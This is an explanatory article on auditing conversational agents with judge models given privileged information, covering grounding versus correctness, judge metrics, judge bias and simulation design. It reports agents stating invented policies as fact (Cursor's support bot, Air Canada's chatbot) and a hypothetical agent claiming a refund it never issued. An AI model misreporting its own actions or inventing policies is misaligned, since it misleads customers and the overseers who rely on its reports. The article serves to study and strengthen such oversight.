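# Judge models with privileged information for auditing whether conversational agents' answers are grounded

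## Ungrounded answers, confident errors and judges with extra information

Many companies now let a conversational agent, a language model that holds a dialogue with a customer or a patient, answer questions that staff used to answer. These agents usually draw on documents and databases, but they can also fluently and confidently state something that neither supports. The software company Anysphere ran into this in April 2025, when users of its coding assistant, Cursor, asked customer support why the program logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that a reply signed "Sam" described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quoted the email as referring to "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. Reports of cancelled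 subscriptions followed, and Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug.

Sam's email answered the question, and the rule sounded like one a software firm might have, so someone reading only the email would have had little reason to doubt it. A reader with the company's actual policies at hand would have caught the error in seconds. Auditing with privileged information uses this difference. A second language model, the judge, reads the conversation along with material that is unavailable to the agent, or to a judge that reads only the conversation.

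### Grounded claims and correct claims

What Sam did is usually called hallucination, a word with at least two senses. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, which covers plausible responses that are false or misleading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for plausible falsehoods, but mentions that it is commonly defined instead as output not grounded in either the training data or the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the material given to the model, and acknowledges that the field has not yet settled on its categories. Vendors add their own senses. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, but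 according to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

The narrower terms "grounded" and "correct" are more useful. A claim is grounded if it is supported by what the agent had already been given or had looked up when it made the claim. A claim is correct if it agrees with the facts, whether or not the agent had evidence for it.

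*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a workable test for the first property. A claim s passes if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. In conversation, the claim often depends on context that the judge has to spell out first. In their example, an agent answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". The judge has to read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" before checking it against a passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. The passage never states his age, but the listener can work it out, so the claim passes. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave open whether P is right.

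Blurring the two properties has a measurable cost. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person mark 900 answers to quiz-style questions for factual errors and then compared those marks with the labels of seven judge models. In one condition the instructions told the judges to look for support in a short reference answer, an answer prepared in advance and known to be acceptable. Judges working this way tended to flag answers that the human reader had passed. The typical trap is a right answer with a true extra detail that the reference happens to omit. For most pairings of judge and answering model, instructions to look for factual errors instead brought the labels closer to the human ones. (A reference answer is also a poor stand-in for grounding, since the agent may never have seen it.)

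Both grounded and ungrounded claims are sometimes true and sometimes false. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The current policy allows 30 days.

| How the agent came to its claim | Grounded? | True? | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current record: it read the returns page now in force | Yes | Yes | "You have 30 days." |
| Stale record: it copied last year's page, still on the server | Yes | No | "You have 60 days." |
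| Lucky guess: it opened nothing and offered a common figure | No | Yes | "You have 30 days." |
| Invention: it opened nothing and made a figure up | No | No | "You have 90 days." |

The stale record is easy to underrate, because the agent has done what its designers asked of it. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a legal research tool that cited a genuine decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. The tool relied, however, on that decision's account of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overturned. The citation was real and the answer was wrong. (The study itself would not call such an answer grounded, because it reserves the word for claims that rest on governing law. In computer science the word usually means only agreement with the source, and that is the sense in the table.)

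A lucky guess counts as a fault even when the customer gets the right answer, because she can't tell that it was luck, and the next customer may be told 90 days. People who consult such systems also often want something they can check, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that they often care about this more than about correctness alone. A right answer is also weak evidence about the sentences around it. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) examined long answers from Pythia 12B, a small and now dated model. In answers that contained the right fact, nearly half of the sentences had no traceable support in the retrieved documents or the training data. The tracing method may have missed support for some of them, as the study acknowledges, but on inspection many put the right names into nonsensical or false statements.

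From the outside, it can be impossible to tell whether a chatbot invented a false answer or took it from an outdated record. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02. The decision does not establish whether the chatbot invented the rule or repeated an outdated script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the airline was liable either way. Later coverage, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), nonetheless treats the policy as a fabrication by the chatbot. An engineer trying to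 prevent a repeat would need to know the cause, because updating a script is much easier than stopping a model from inventing policies.

Confidence is distinct from both grounding and correctness. A confidently wrong reply states a false claim without expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Part of their explanation is that most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune models to such tests are rewarding bluffing. A confidently wrong reply can also come from a document, as with the agent that copied last year's returns page. And an agent can make an ungrounded,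 false suggestion without being confidently wrong, for example by saying "possibly 90 days, but please check".

### Judge models

Here, a judge is a separate language model that reads a conversation and reports what is wrong with it. Judges are used in place of human readers mainly because of volume. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) notes that experts needed substantial effort to annotate the few thousand outputs in each test collection it used, and that a deployed system can produce that many in seconds. Careful reading is also slow. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about audio, requires every claim in a response to be checked against the relevant evidence. It counts an unsupported detail as a hallucination even when the main answer is right, but does not count an open expression of uncertainty as one. Its developers considered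 exhaustive human checking impractical and used a judge model instead.

Kumar and colleagues describe how the judge's input varies between checks. A general-purpose judge receives the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a reference answer. Checks designed for summaries, or for agents that retrieve documents, add the source text. Standard templates have no slot for the operator's instructions to the agent or for the tools it called. Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" if it receives the answer, and sometimes the question, without the evidence the answer had to be consistent with. An "informed" judge is the same model with that evidence added.

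### Three kinds of privileged information

The phrase "privileged information" comes from machine learning. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) proposed that a teacher could give a learning program hidden information, such as explanations and comparisons, along with its training examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) explain that this information is called privileged because the learner has it for the training examples but not for the test. A judge with privileged information, by contrast, has the extra material while it grades, and the agent or a blind judge does not have it.

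"Extra material" covers very different things, though, and they catch different errors.

A judge can be given **what the agent saw but an ordinary judge does not**: the retrieved documents, the operator's instructions and the tool record, which logs every search, lookup and action with its results. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives its judge the context the agent received and asks whether the agent's beliefs and decisions are faithful to it. With this material, a judge can determine whether a claim is grounded, and so catch both lucky guesses and inventions. It often cannot tell the two apart, because the documents may not cover the point. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore separates "refuted" claims from "ungrounded" ones, which the passages do not support but which may still be true. The judge cannot catch errors that come from an outdated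 record, because if it is given last year's returns page, it will find "60 days" there just as the agent did.

*GroundEval* (2026) describes an agent that was asked whether an employee named Jamie had created a page on a certain date in Confluence, a shared workspace for company documents. The agent answered that Jamie had not, and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant page. It had never opened a readily accessible document that would have disproved this. Two judges that received only the question and the answer scored the response 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". The benchmark's own score, computed from the tool record and the list of places the agent could have searched, was 0.273. Claims that something does *not* exist are especially vulnerable to this problem, because only a sufficiently complete search can ground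 them.

A judge that has a document the agent never opened can tell when an invented claim is false. It can also detect a claim taken from a stale record if it has the current record too. The document alone can't expose a lucky guess, because "30 days" matches the current returns page whether or not the agent read it. To detect a lucky guess, the judge also needs the record of the agent's tool calls.

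**What the agent could not have known.** This category includes the hidden facts of a simulated scenario and the private knowledge of another person in the conversation. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests how well agents manage private information, the judge receives the full transcript, a note of who could see each message, a summary of what every participant knows, and a table of who owns each item of information. A judge that has the true facts can detect false claims that no source available to the agent would have contradicted, such as an invented answer on a matter with no accessible record, or an outdated figure from the only page available. A table of who knew what can also expose some lucky guesses. If only the customer knew why a parcel came back, and she never said, then an agent that states the reason correctly was either guessing or had access to leaked details of the scenario.

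This last sort of material creates a fairness problem. If an agent copied the only returns page it could reach and that page was wrong, a judge should report that the answer was false, but this doesn't show that the agent should have answered differently. Judging the agent's conduct requires different evidence from judging the claim, and a judge with all the information can easily treat a false claim as proof of bad conduct.

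### Scoring the judge

Judge models also make mistakes, so researchers compare their verdicts with trusted labels, usually from humans. Suppose people find 20 of 100 replies faulty, and a judge model then evaluates the same 100. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reply | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound reply | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

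Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of sound replies that the judge does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are faulty, here 15 of 23, or about 0.65.

The judge in the table has a plain accuracy of 87%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 80%. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of never flagging by averaging recall and specificity. The judge in the table gets (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825, and the judge that flags nothing gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which is chance.

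Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 23% of replies and the human readers fault 20%. If their judgments were independent, they would both object to 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of replies and both accept 0.77 × 0.80 = 61.6%, so they would agree on 66.2% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.808 on 300 answers, which the researchers consider strong.

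Of these measures, precision falls most when faults are rare, and in a mature system they may be very rare. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspection found faults in 1.97% of cases for the latest version of a food-delivery company's service agent. If 20 of 1,000 replies are faulty and the judge's recall and specificity are unchanged, it still flags 15 of the faulty replies, but now it also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Precision falls from 0.65 to 0.13, and nearly seven in eight flags are false alarms.

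## Why the answer alone does not show whether it is grounded

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The exchange comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers from document-retrieving assistants with errors marked by human annotators, who labeled this reply as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the reply and asked whether it contained an error, and the judge found none in three independent runs. When they added the three passages, the same judge flagged the reply because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 to $500.

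The judge's first three verdicts are understandable, because the reply's wording doesn't show whether the passages covered cost. If they hadn't, the reply would have been right, since an assistant should decline to guess when its documents don't cover a question.

### One answer, two situations

The reply is acceptable if the passages contain no information about cost, and unacceptable if they give a price range. A judge that receives only the reply has the same input in both situations, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Whether it passes or flags the reply, it will be wrong in one of them. Language models usually answer partly at random, so a judge may flag the reply on one run and pass it on the next, but it is no more likely to flag the reply when the passages contain a price than when they don't.

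How often the judge goes wrong depends on how common each situation is. For a fixed answer y, its accuracy cannot exceed

max { P(acceptable | y), P(unacceptable | y) },

where P(acceptable | y) is the share of occasions on which y is acceptable, out of all the occasions on which the agent gives it.

Suppose the assistant gives this reply, word for word, 100 times, and the reply is acceptable 70 times and unacceptable 30 times. A judge that sees only the reply is right 70 times if it passes every copy, 30 times if it flags every copy, and on average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 times if it flags a random fifth of them. No policy averages more than 70, whereas a judge that also reads the passages could in principle get all 100 right. Even 70% overstates how well the first judge can tell acceptable copies from unacceptable ones. If it flags a share q of the copies, it catches on average a share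 q of the unacceptable ones and passes a share 1 − q of the acceptable ones, so its balanced accuracy is (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5, which is chance, whatever q is.

For a batch of different answers, the limit is the average of the limits for each answer, weighted by how often each occurs. If half the batch consists of the reply above and the other half of a reply that is unacceptable nine times in ten, the limit is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8. A blind judge can therefore beat chance by identifying the kinds of answer that tend to be bad, but it still can't separate the good copies of the same answer from the bad ones.

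This point is an instance of the data-processing inequality in information theory. If an observer learns about one thing only through a second, no amount of processing the second can reveal more about the first than the second already contains. Here the judge learns about the passages only through the reply. The reply contains some information about them, since an assistant is presumably more likely to say that it cannot determine a cost when its passages omit one. A more capable judge, or one that reasons for longer, may extract more of that information but can't add to it.

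The judge does not need to see everything the agent saw. Kumar and colleagues state formally that two situations can safely look alike to the judge if every possible answer deserves the same verdict in both. The sentence with the price range would have been enough to judge the second-floor reply.

### Ashby's two kinds of regulator

Kumar and colleagues connect this limit to the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves. Ashby classified regulators by where they get their information. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the distinction with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. This regulator is "error-controlled", and it can only partly succeed because it cannot act until something has already gone wrong. The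 cow also has nerves in its skin that sense cold air, and these let it respond before its blood cools. This regulation is "cause-controlled" and could in principle be perfect.

Kumar and colleagues interpret a judge that sees only the output as error-controlled, meaning that it can respond only to errors that show in the output. If the judge also sees the material the output had to be consistent with, it can detect the cause of those errors too.

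The comparison is useful, but it understates the blind judge's disadvantage. The cow's brain does detect that the blood has cooled, only late. The judge that read the second-floor reply did not detect the error at all, because the error lay in the relation between the reply and a passage the judge did not have. The conclusion rests on the argument from two situations, which does not depend on cybernetics.

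The theory was also poor at predicting numbers. Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable clauses and set a threshold for each. They tested 81, of which 32 met the threshold. Every prediction that used an information-theoretic quantity to forecast results for individual items failed or came out null. Most of the successful predictions were qualitative, such as the gap between blind and informed judges, and Kumar and colleagues ask readers to rely on the measurements rather than the framing.

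### What a judge can recover without the evidence

What a judge model learned in training is most useful for catching claims that are false about the world at large. For example, it can reject the claim that a second floor costs four dollars without seeing any passage. This knowledge is less useful for deciding whether a claim is grounded. A judge that knows building prices well still doesn't know what three particular passages said about them, so it will accept a lucky guess because the guess is true. It may also know nothing relevant about private matters, such as whether Anysphere limited its subscriptions to one device, which only Anysphere could confirm.

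If stored knowledge could make up for missing evidence, larger and more capable models should do markedly better as blind judges. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. Without the document, all three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, well below any judge's score with it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to establish a ceiling, but the result gives little reason to expect that a more expensive model would solve the problem.

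Answers can also contradict themselves. If an agent says in one sentence that a customer has 30 days to return her shoes and in the next that she has 60, a judge can tell that something is wrong without seeing the returns page. The limit still holds, because the contradiction is part of y and makes P(unacceptable | y) close to 1. But ungrounded answers are often consistent. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to their blind judge, recall on 400 RAGTruth answers with marked errors fell from 0.648 to 0.299. False alarms also fell, from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The marked errors contradicted the source, not the rest of the answer, and a check for internal consistency does not detect errors of that kind.

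The user's question provides better hints. Suppose that, of the 100 identical replies above, 40 answered questions about common building jobs, for which the retrieved passages usually include a price, and 60 answered questions about obscure jobs. Suppose 28 of the first group and 2 of the second were unacceptable. A judge that sees the questions can flag the 40 and pass the 60, and be right 28 + 58 = 86 times, which raises the limit from 70 to 86. It cannot avoid the remaining mistakes, 12 sound replies flagged and 2 faulty ones passed, without seeing the passages.

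In practice a question may also lead a judge astray. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues found that adding the question made almost no difference to blind judges. On HaluEval, a set of questions each paired with a correct and a hallucinated answer, it did harm: the blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer and then to hold the agent to it. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is a guess.)

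The limit is therefore real, but it varies, because P(acceptable | …) is conditioned on everything the judge has besides the answer and also depends on the agent. If the retrieval system improves until the passages almost always include a price, the second-floor reply will nearly always be wrong, and a blind judge that flags every copy of it will score very well. On HaluEval the blind judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.790 from the answers alone, far above the figures for the 1,100 claims, presumably because many of the hallucinated answers could be recognized by their wording. A blind judge's score on one test collection is a poor guide to its score on another.

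### Why the judge should be a different model

The argument so far applies whether or not the judge and the agent are the same model, but there are separate reasons to use different ones. One is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If an agent invents a 90-day return period because its model assigns that figure a high probability, a judge built on the same model will probably do the same. Jiang and colleagues warn that such shared errors can reinforce confident mistakes, and they use an outside model to inspect their food-delivery agent's conversations.

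Having a different model check the answer helps only somewhat, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper then used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer correct if it matched their own. Such a judge approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it would approve all of its own answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from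 the same company.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) gives a more hopeful figure. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept making the same mistake, so that asking it repeatedly would expose nothing, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, including those that Llama answered correctly. In *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), comparing a model's answers with those of another model improved the detection of hallucinations even when the other model was weaker.

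Adding more judges brings diminishing returns, for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual correction for correlated measurements makes them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, as the paper reports. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge from two vendors and found that the two kinds tended to err in the same places.

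Judges also prefer their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may simply be right, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates cannot be used to separate the two explanations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much, so switching to another model in the same family does little to help. Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't help either, since the bias was, if anything, slightly smaller when judges could see the names.

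The size of the effect varies considerably. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of familiarity, meaning how predictable the judge found the text. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions, which is of little concern. None of these figures comes from checking whether a conversational agent's answers are grounded, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also measured self-preference, lists dialogue and agent tasks among those that still need study. The case for using a separate judge to check grounding is therefore reasonable, but it rests on analogy with other tasks.

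Using a separate model as the judge does not supply the missing evidence either. If ten blind judges from ten companies vote on the second-floor reply, their majority verdict still depends only on the reply and the models' background knowledge. They may well all agree, which would make a wrong verdict look more reliable than it is.

The choice of judge model matters even when the judge has the evidence. The assistant that wrote the second-floor reply had all three passages and still missed the price. A judge built on the same model would have a fair chance of catching the mistake, since looking for an error is a different task from answering a question, but it might also misread the passage in the same way. A different model is useful for that kind of failure. It would not help with the agent that copied last year's returns page, because any judge needs the current page to catch that error.

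## Who sees what in a simulated conversation

In a live service, the evidence a judge needs may be hard to find later. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and last year's returns page may disappear with the next update. In a simulation, the developers write down the facts before the conversation starts, so they can give the judge all of them. But the file containing these facts also contains the answers to the test, and several language models have to work from parts of it. If one of them is given the wrong part, the result may be worthless.

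### The record for order 118

The scenario record is the hidden file that specifies the facts, the user's goal and the expected outcome of a simulated conversation. For example, a shop's developers might write one to test their agent on late returns.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Today's date | 10 April |
| User's goal | Return the shoes from order 118 and get her money back |
| What the user knows | The order number, and that the shoes don't fit |
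| Order record | Order 118, delivered on 3 March, no refund issued |
| Returns policy | Returns allowed for 30 days after delivery; refunds arrive in three business days |
| Agent's tools | Look up an order, open the policy, issue a refund |
| Expected outcome | The agent opens the policy, explains that the return window closed on 2 April, and issues no refund |

The simulated user, a language model playing the customer, says that the shoes from order 118 don't fit and she wants a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds the delivery date but never opens the return policy. It replies that the order came on 3 March, that the return window is 60 days, that it has started the refund, and that the money will arrive in three business days. The customer thanks it and leaves. The tool record shows only the order lookup and no refund call.

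By 10 April, 38 days have passed since delivery, so the customer is eight days late. She doesn't know that, and as far as she can tell, the agent has solved her problem in one message.

An error in the record can make the judge's verdict wrong. If the shop had shortened its window from 60 days to 30 but not updated an expected outcome, the judge would fault any agent that read the policy correctly. Jiang and colleagues, who test new versions of their food-delivery agent in a simulator, therefore require every part of a test case to refer to the same version of the policy, and they drop any case with a missing part. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGen, a PayPal system that generates conversations for training agents. In StateGen, a program checks each record for contradictions, such as a customer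 who wants to dispute a charge when the records contain no matching transaction. A language model then assesses whether the user can achieve the goal and whether the expected outcome is plausible.

### One view per role

No participant should receive the whole record while the conversation is running. Besides the simulated user, the agent and the judge, a simulation usually has a tool or environment simulator, which answers the agent's tool calls as the shop's computers would, and a state tracker, which keeps the shop's records current, for example by marking an order as refunded. Some designs combine the two.

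| Role | What it may see | What it must not see |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Her goal, what she knows at the start, and the messages and pages that reach her | The shop's records, the agent's tool calls, the expected outcome |
| Agent | Its instructions, the conversation, and the results of its own tool calls | Records it hasn't looked up, facts the user hasn't mentioned, the expected outcome |
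| Tool or environment simulator | The shop's records as they stand, and the call it has to answer | The expected outcome |
| State tracker | The starting records, and each tool call with its result | The expected outcome |
| Judge | The scenario record, the transcript and the tool record, once the conversation has ended | Which model it is grading |

Jiang and colleagues define the division formally. A test case is

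e = (φ, x₀, c, b, Ω),

where φ is the user's situation, x₀ the initial state of the business records, c the agent's policy, tools and instructions, b the decision that the case tests, and Ω the criteria for passing. A coordinating component, the orchestrator, gives φ to the simulated user, x₀ to the environment simulator and c to the agent. It reserves b and Ω for the assessment after the run. Nothing that acts during the conversation holds Ω, so changing the criteria and leaving the rest alone could not change how the conversation goes. (Here c includes the policy, whereas the agent in the order-118 test has to open it.)

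If the simulated customer could read the shop's policy, she might write, "I know I've missed the 30 days, but they don't fit," and the agent would learn the correct window without looking it up. If the agent then repeated the figure, its claim would be grounded, because the customer had supplied the evidence, but the test would no longer show whether the agent looks things up. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by tying each of the user's possible reactions to a signal, such as a message that an order has arrived, and making the reaction available only after the user has seen that signal. The developers of the order-118 test might specify that the customer asks for an exception once she learns that the window has closed. She never asks for one in the conversation above because the agent never tells her that it has closed.

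Telling the simulated user too little also causes problems. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) presents Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a simulation method for shopping and payment agents, also developed at PayPal. When the researchers removed a random share of the user's facts from the scenario records, the simulated user made up more facts. Removing facts about the business made the simulated tools invent more as well.

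Taken literally, StateGen's published pseudocode shows the simulated user the results of tool calls, because it appends them to the running conversation and gives the user all of it. In the order-118 test, the customer would read the shop's response to the order lookup. Chuang and colleagues give their simulated user only the messages that the agent addresses to her.

The agent can also learn hidden facts by accident when a tool returns too much. If the order lookup returned the delivery date and the line "returnable until 2 April", the agent would have evidence about the return window without opening the policy. A judge that checked the tool record only for a policy lookup would then wrongly treat a correct answer as a guess.

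Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, deal with the same boundary in companion chatbots. Their simulated user has an inventory of things she might disclose, ranging from surface facts to deep fears. In one example, a woman complains in her opening message that her parents are pressing her to meet prospective husbands. She also fears that nobody will ever want her, but she can reveal this only after the agent has earned her trust, and she might not even then. If the agent could read the inventory, it could ask about each item in turn, and the test would measure how much of the list it had covered instead of whether people open up to it.

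A tool simulator that can read the expected outcome may bring that outcome about. In a second record, identical to the first except that order 118 arrived on 20 March, the customer is in time and the expected outcome is a refund. A simulator that moved the records towards that outcome would mark the order as refunded even though the agent never made the call, and the agent would pass. Jiang and colleagues call this and the over-informed user "self-confirming" loops, and their division of views excludes both. They also recommend pairs of cases like these, where one fact changes the correct decision, because such pairs show whether the agent decides from what it looked up or gives everyone the same answer.

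The state tracker may mistake the agent's claims for completed actions. The agent told the customer that it had started the refund. If the tracker records a refund because of that statement, the final records will support the agent's false claim, and a judge that relies on them will miss the error. In Jiang and colleagues' simulator, the agent's statements never change the records, and a refund exists only if the environment simulator has executed a valid refund call. Chuang and colleagues have a similar rule that a call changes the records only if the tool's response indicates success. But their tracker is a language model that reads the whole conversation, including the agent's claims, so the rule holds only if the model follows it.

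The judge may read everything, but only after the conversation ends, because a judge that could prompt the participants might help produce what it was looking for. Jiang and colleagues also keep model identities and earlier quality labels out of their inspections, because a judge could use them as shortcuts instead of examining the conversation.

### Running and closing the conversation

A run starts when the orchestrator has loaded each view and the simulated user sends her opening message. The agent may make several tool calls before it replies. In the simulator that Jiang and colleagues describe, each call goes to the environment simulator, which reports that it executed the action, that it rejected the action under the business rules, or that the call failed for technical reasons. Lookups leave the records unchanged, and repeating a refund request does not pay the customer twice. The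 assessment later receives the trace of calls and results, along with a log of every change to the records.

It matters that the simulation, not the agent, writes this log, because the agent's account of its own work may be wrong. If asked to summarise what it did on order 118, the agent might well list a refund, even though the log shows only one lookup.

The simulator also has a virtual clock, which the orchestrator moves forward when a conversation has to wait, for example for a refund review. Scheduled events take effect only when the clock passes their scheduled time. With a clock like this, the order-118 test could jump ahead a week and have the customer return to ask where her money is. No payment would have arrived, because the agent never called the refund tool.

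A conversation ends when the user closes it, when the agent hands it to a human, or when it reaches a limit. Both PayPal systems stop after ten turns, and StateGen also allows at most five tool calls per turn. In Proxy State-Based Evaluation, the simulated user sends a closing signal when it judges that its goal has been met. On order 118, the user would send this signal right after the agent says that the refund is on its way, so the signal is poor evidence that the agent did its job.

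### Who keeps the shop's records

The designs differ most in how they maintain the records during the run. The strictest uses a real database. In tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, a language model plays the customer, but the tools are ordinary code that reads and writes a database. A program then compares the final database with the one the task's author expected, so the test needs no judge model.

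This check gives the same verdict on the same records every time, and fluent wording doesn't affect it. It also accepts any sequence of calls that produces the correct final database. But it would miss most of what went wrong with order 118. The final database matches the expected one exactly because the agent correctly issued no refund, although it told the customer otherwise. tau-bench also checks replies for information that the author listed in advance, and the agent would fail this check if the author had listed the 30-day window. However, searching for required facts doesn't detect additional false claims.

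Chuang and colleagues instead object to how much work databases take to build. They cite AppWorld, a similar benchmark, whose developers wrote about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and some 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. Their method replaces the database with a language model that infers what a database would contain at each step. They call these inferred contents the proxy state. "Verifiable" in their title means that people can audit the structured comparison, not that software has established the facts.

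How well this works depends on the tracker. Three people checked 50 of its updates, each made right after a tool call, and by majority vote judged 92% correct. If mistakes were independent and carried forward, about two in three conversations with five calls would end with correct records (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). Chuang and colleagues reduce this risk by having the tracker rebuild the state from the full history at every step instead of editing its previous version. Mistakes can still spread through the simulated tools, which take their answers from the current state. With a weaker model as the tracker, the rate at which these tools invented information rose from 1.33% to 3.61%.

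StateGen instead uses a state manager, also a language model, to update the previous state after each call. The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that a tool with write permission created. Under this rule, a simulated order lookup could not produce an order 119 that nobody had placed. Khedar and colleagues support the design with a mean score of 9.66 out of 10 for "tool-call hallucination" across 49,331 conversations. But that criterion measures whether the *agent* invented calls, parameters or results, while the state manager is meant to stop the *tool simulator* from inventing records. They also give no figure for the same simulation without a state manager, so the score is weak evidence that the state manager works. They acknowledge that a language model is not a database and may mishandle complex updates.

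Jiang and colleagues maintain the records with fixed rules, so repeated runs of a case differ only because of the two language models, the simulated user and the agent. The records are as dependable as tau-bench's, and the simulator must also be built for the specific business, because someone has to specify what each action does to an order. When the policy changes, their system generates a fixed set of test cases from the new policy, so every version of the agent faces the same cases until the policy changes again.

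Fixed rules seem better for testing grounding wherever a company has the resources for them, because a language model keeping the records could accept the most serious false statement about order 118, that the refund had started.

### What reaches the judge

Even when a complete record exists, the judge may receive only part of it. StateGen's judge gets the transcript and the expected final state, which covers changes to the records and actions the agent should take. It does not get the starting facts. On order 118, this would be enough to check the 60-day claim if the developers had written "explains that the 30-day window has closed" into the expected outcome. If they had written only "no refund issued", the judge would have no evidence about the claim, because the agent never opened the policy and so it isn't in the transcript.

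Chuang and colleagues use two judges. One compares the final state and the conversation with the expected outcome and decides whether the agent completed the goal or, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. The other checks only the simulated user and the simulated tools for hallucinations. Neither is specifically assigned to check whether the agent had evidence for what it said. An agent that correctly guessed the 30-day window without opening the policy could therefore pass, unless the expected behaviour included opening it.

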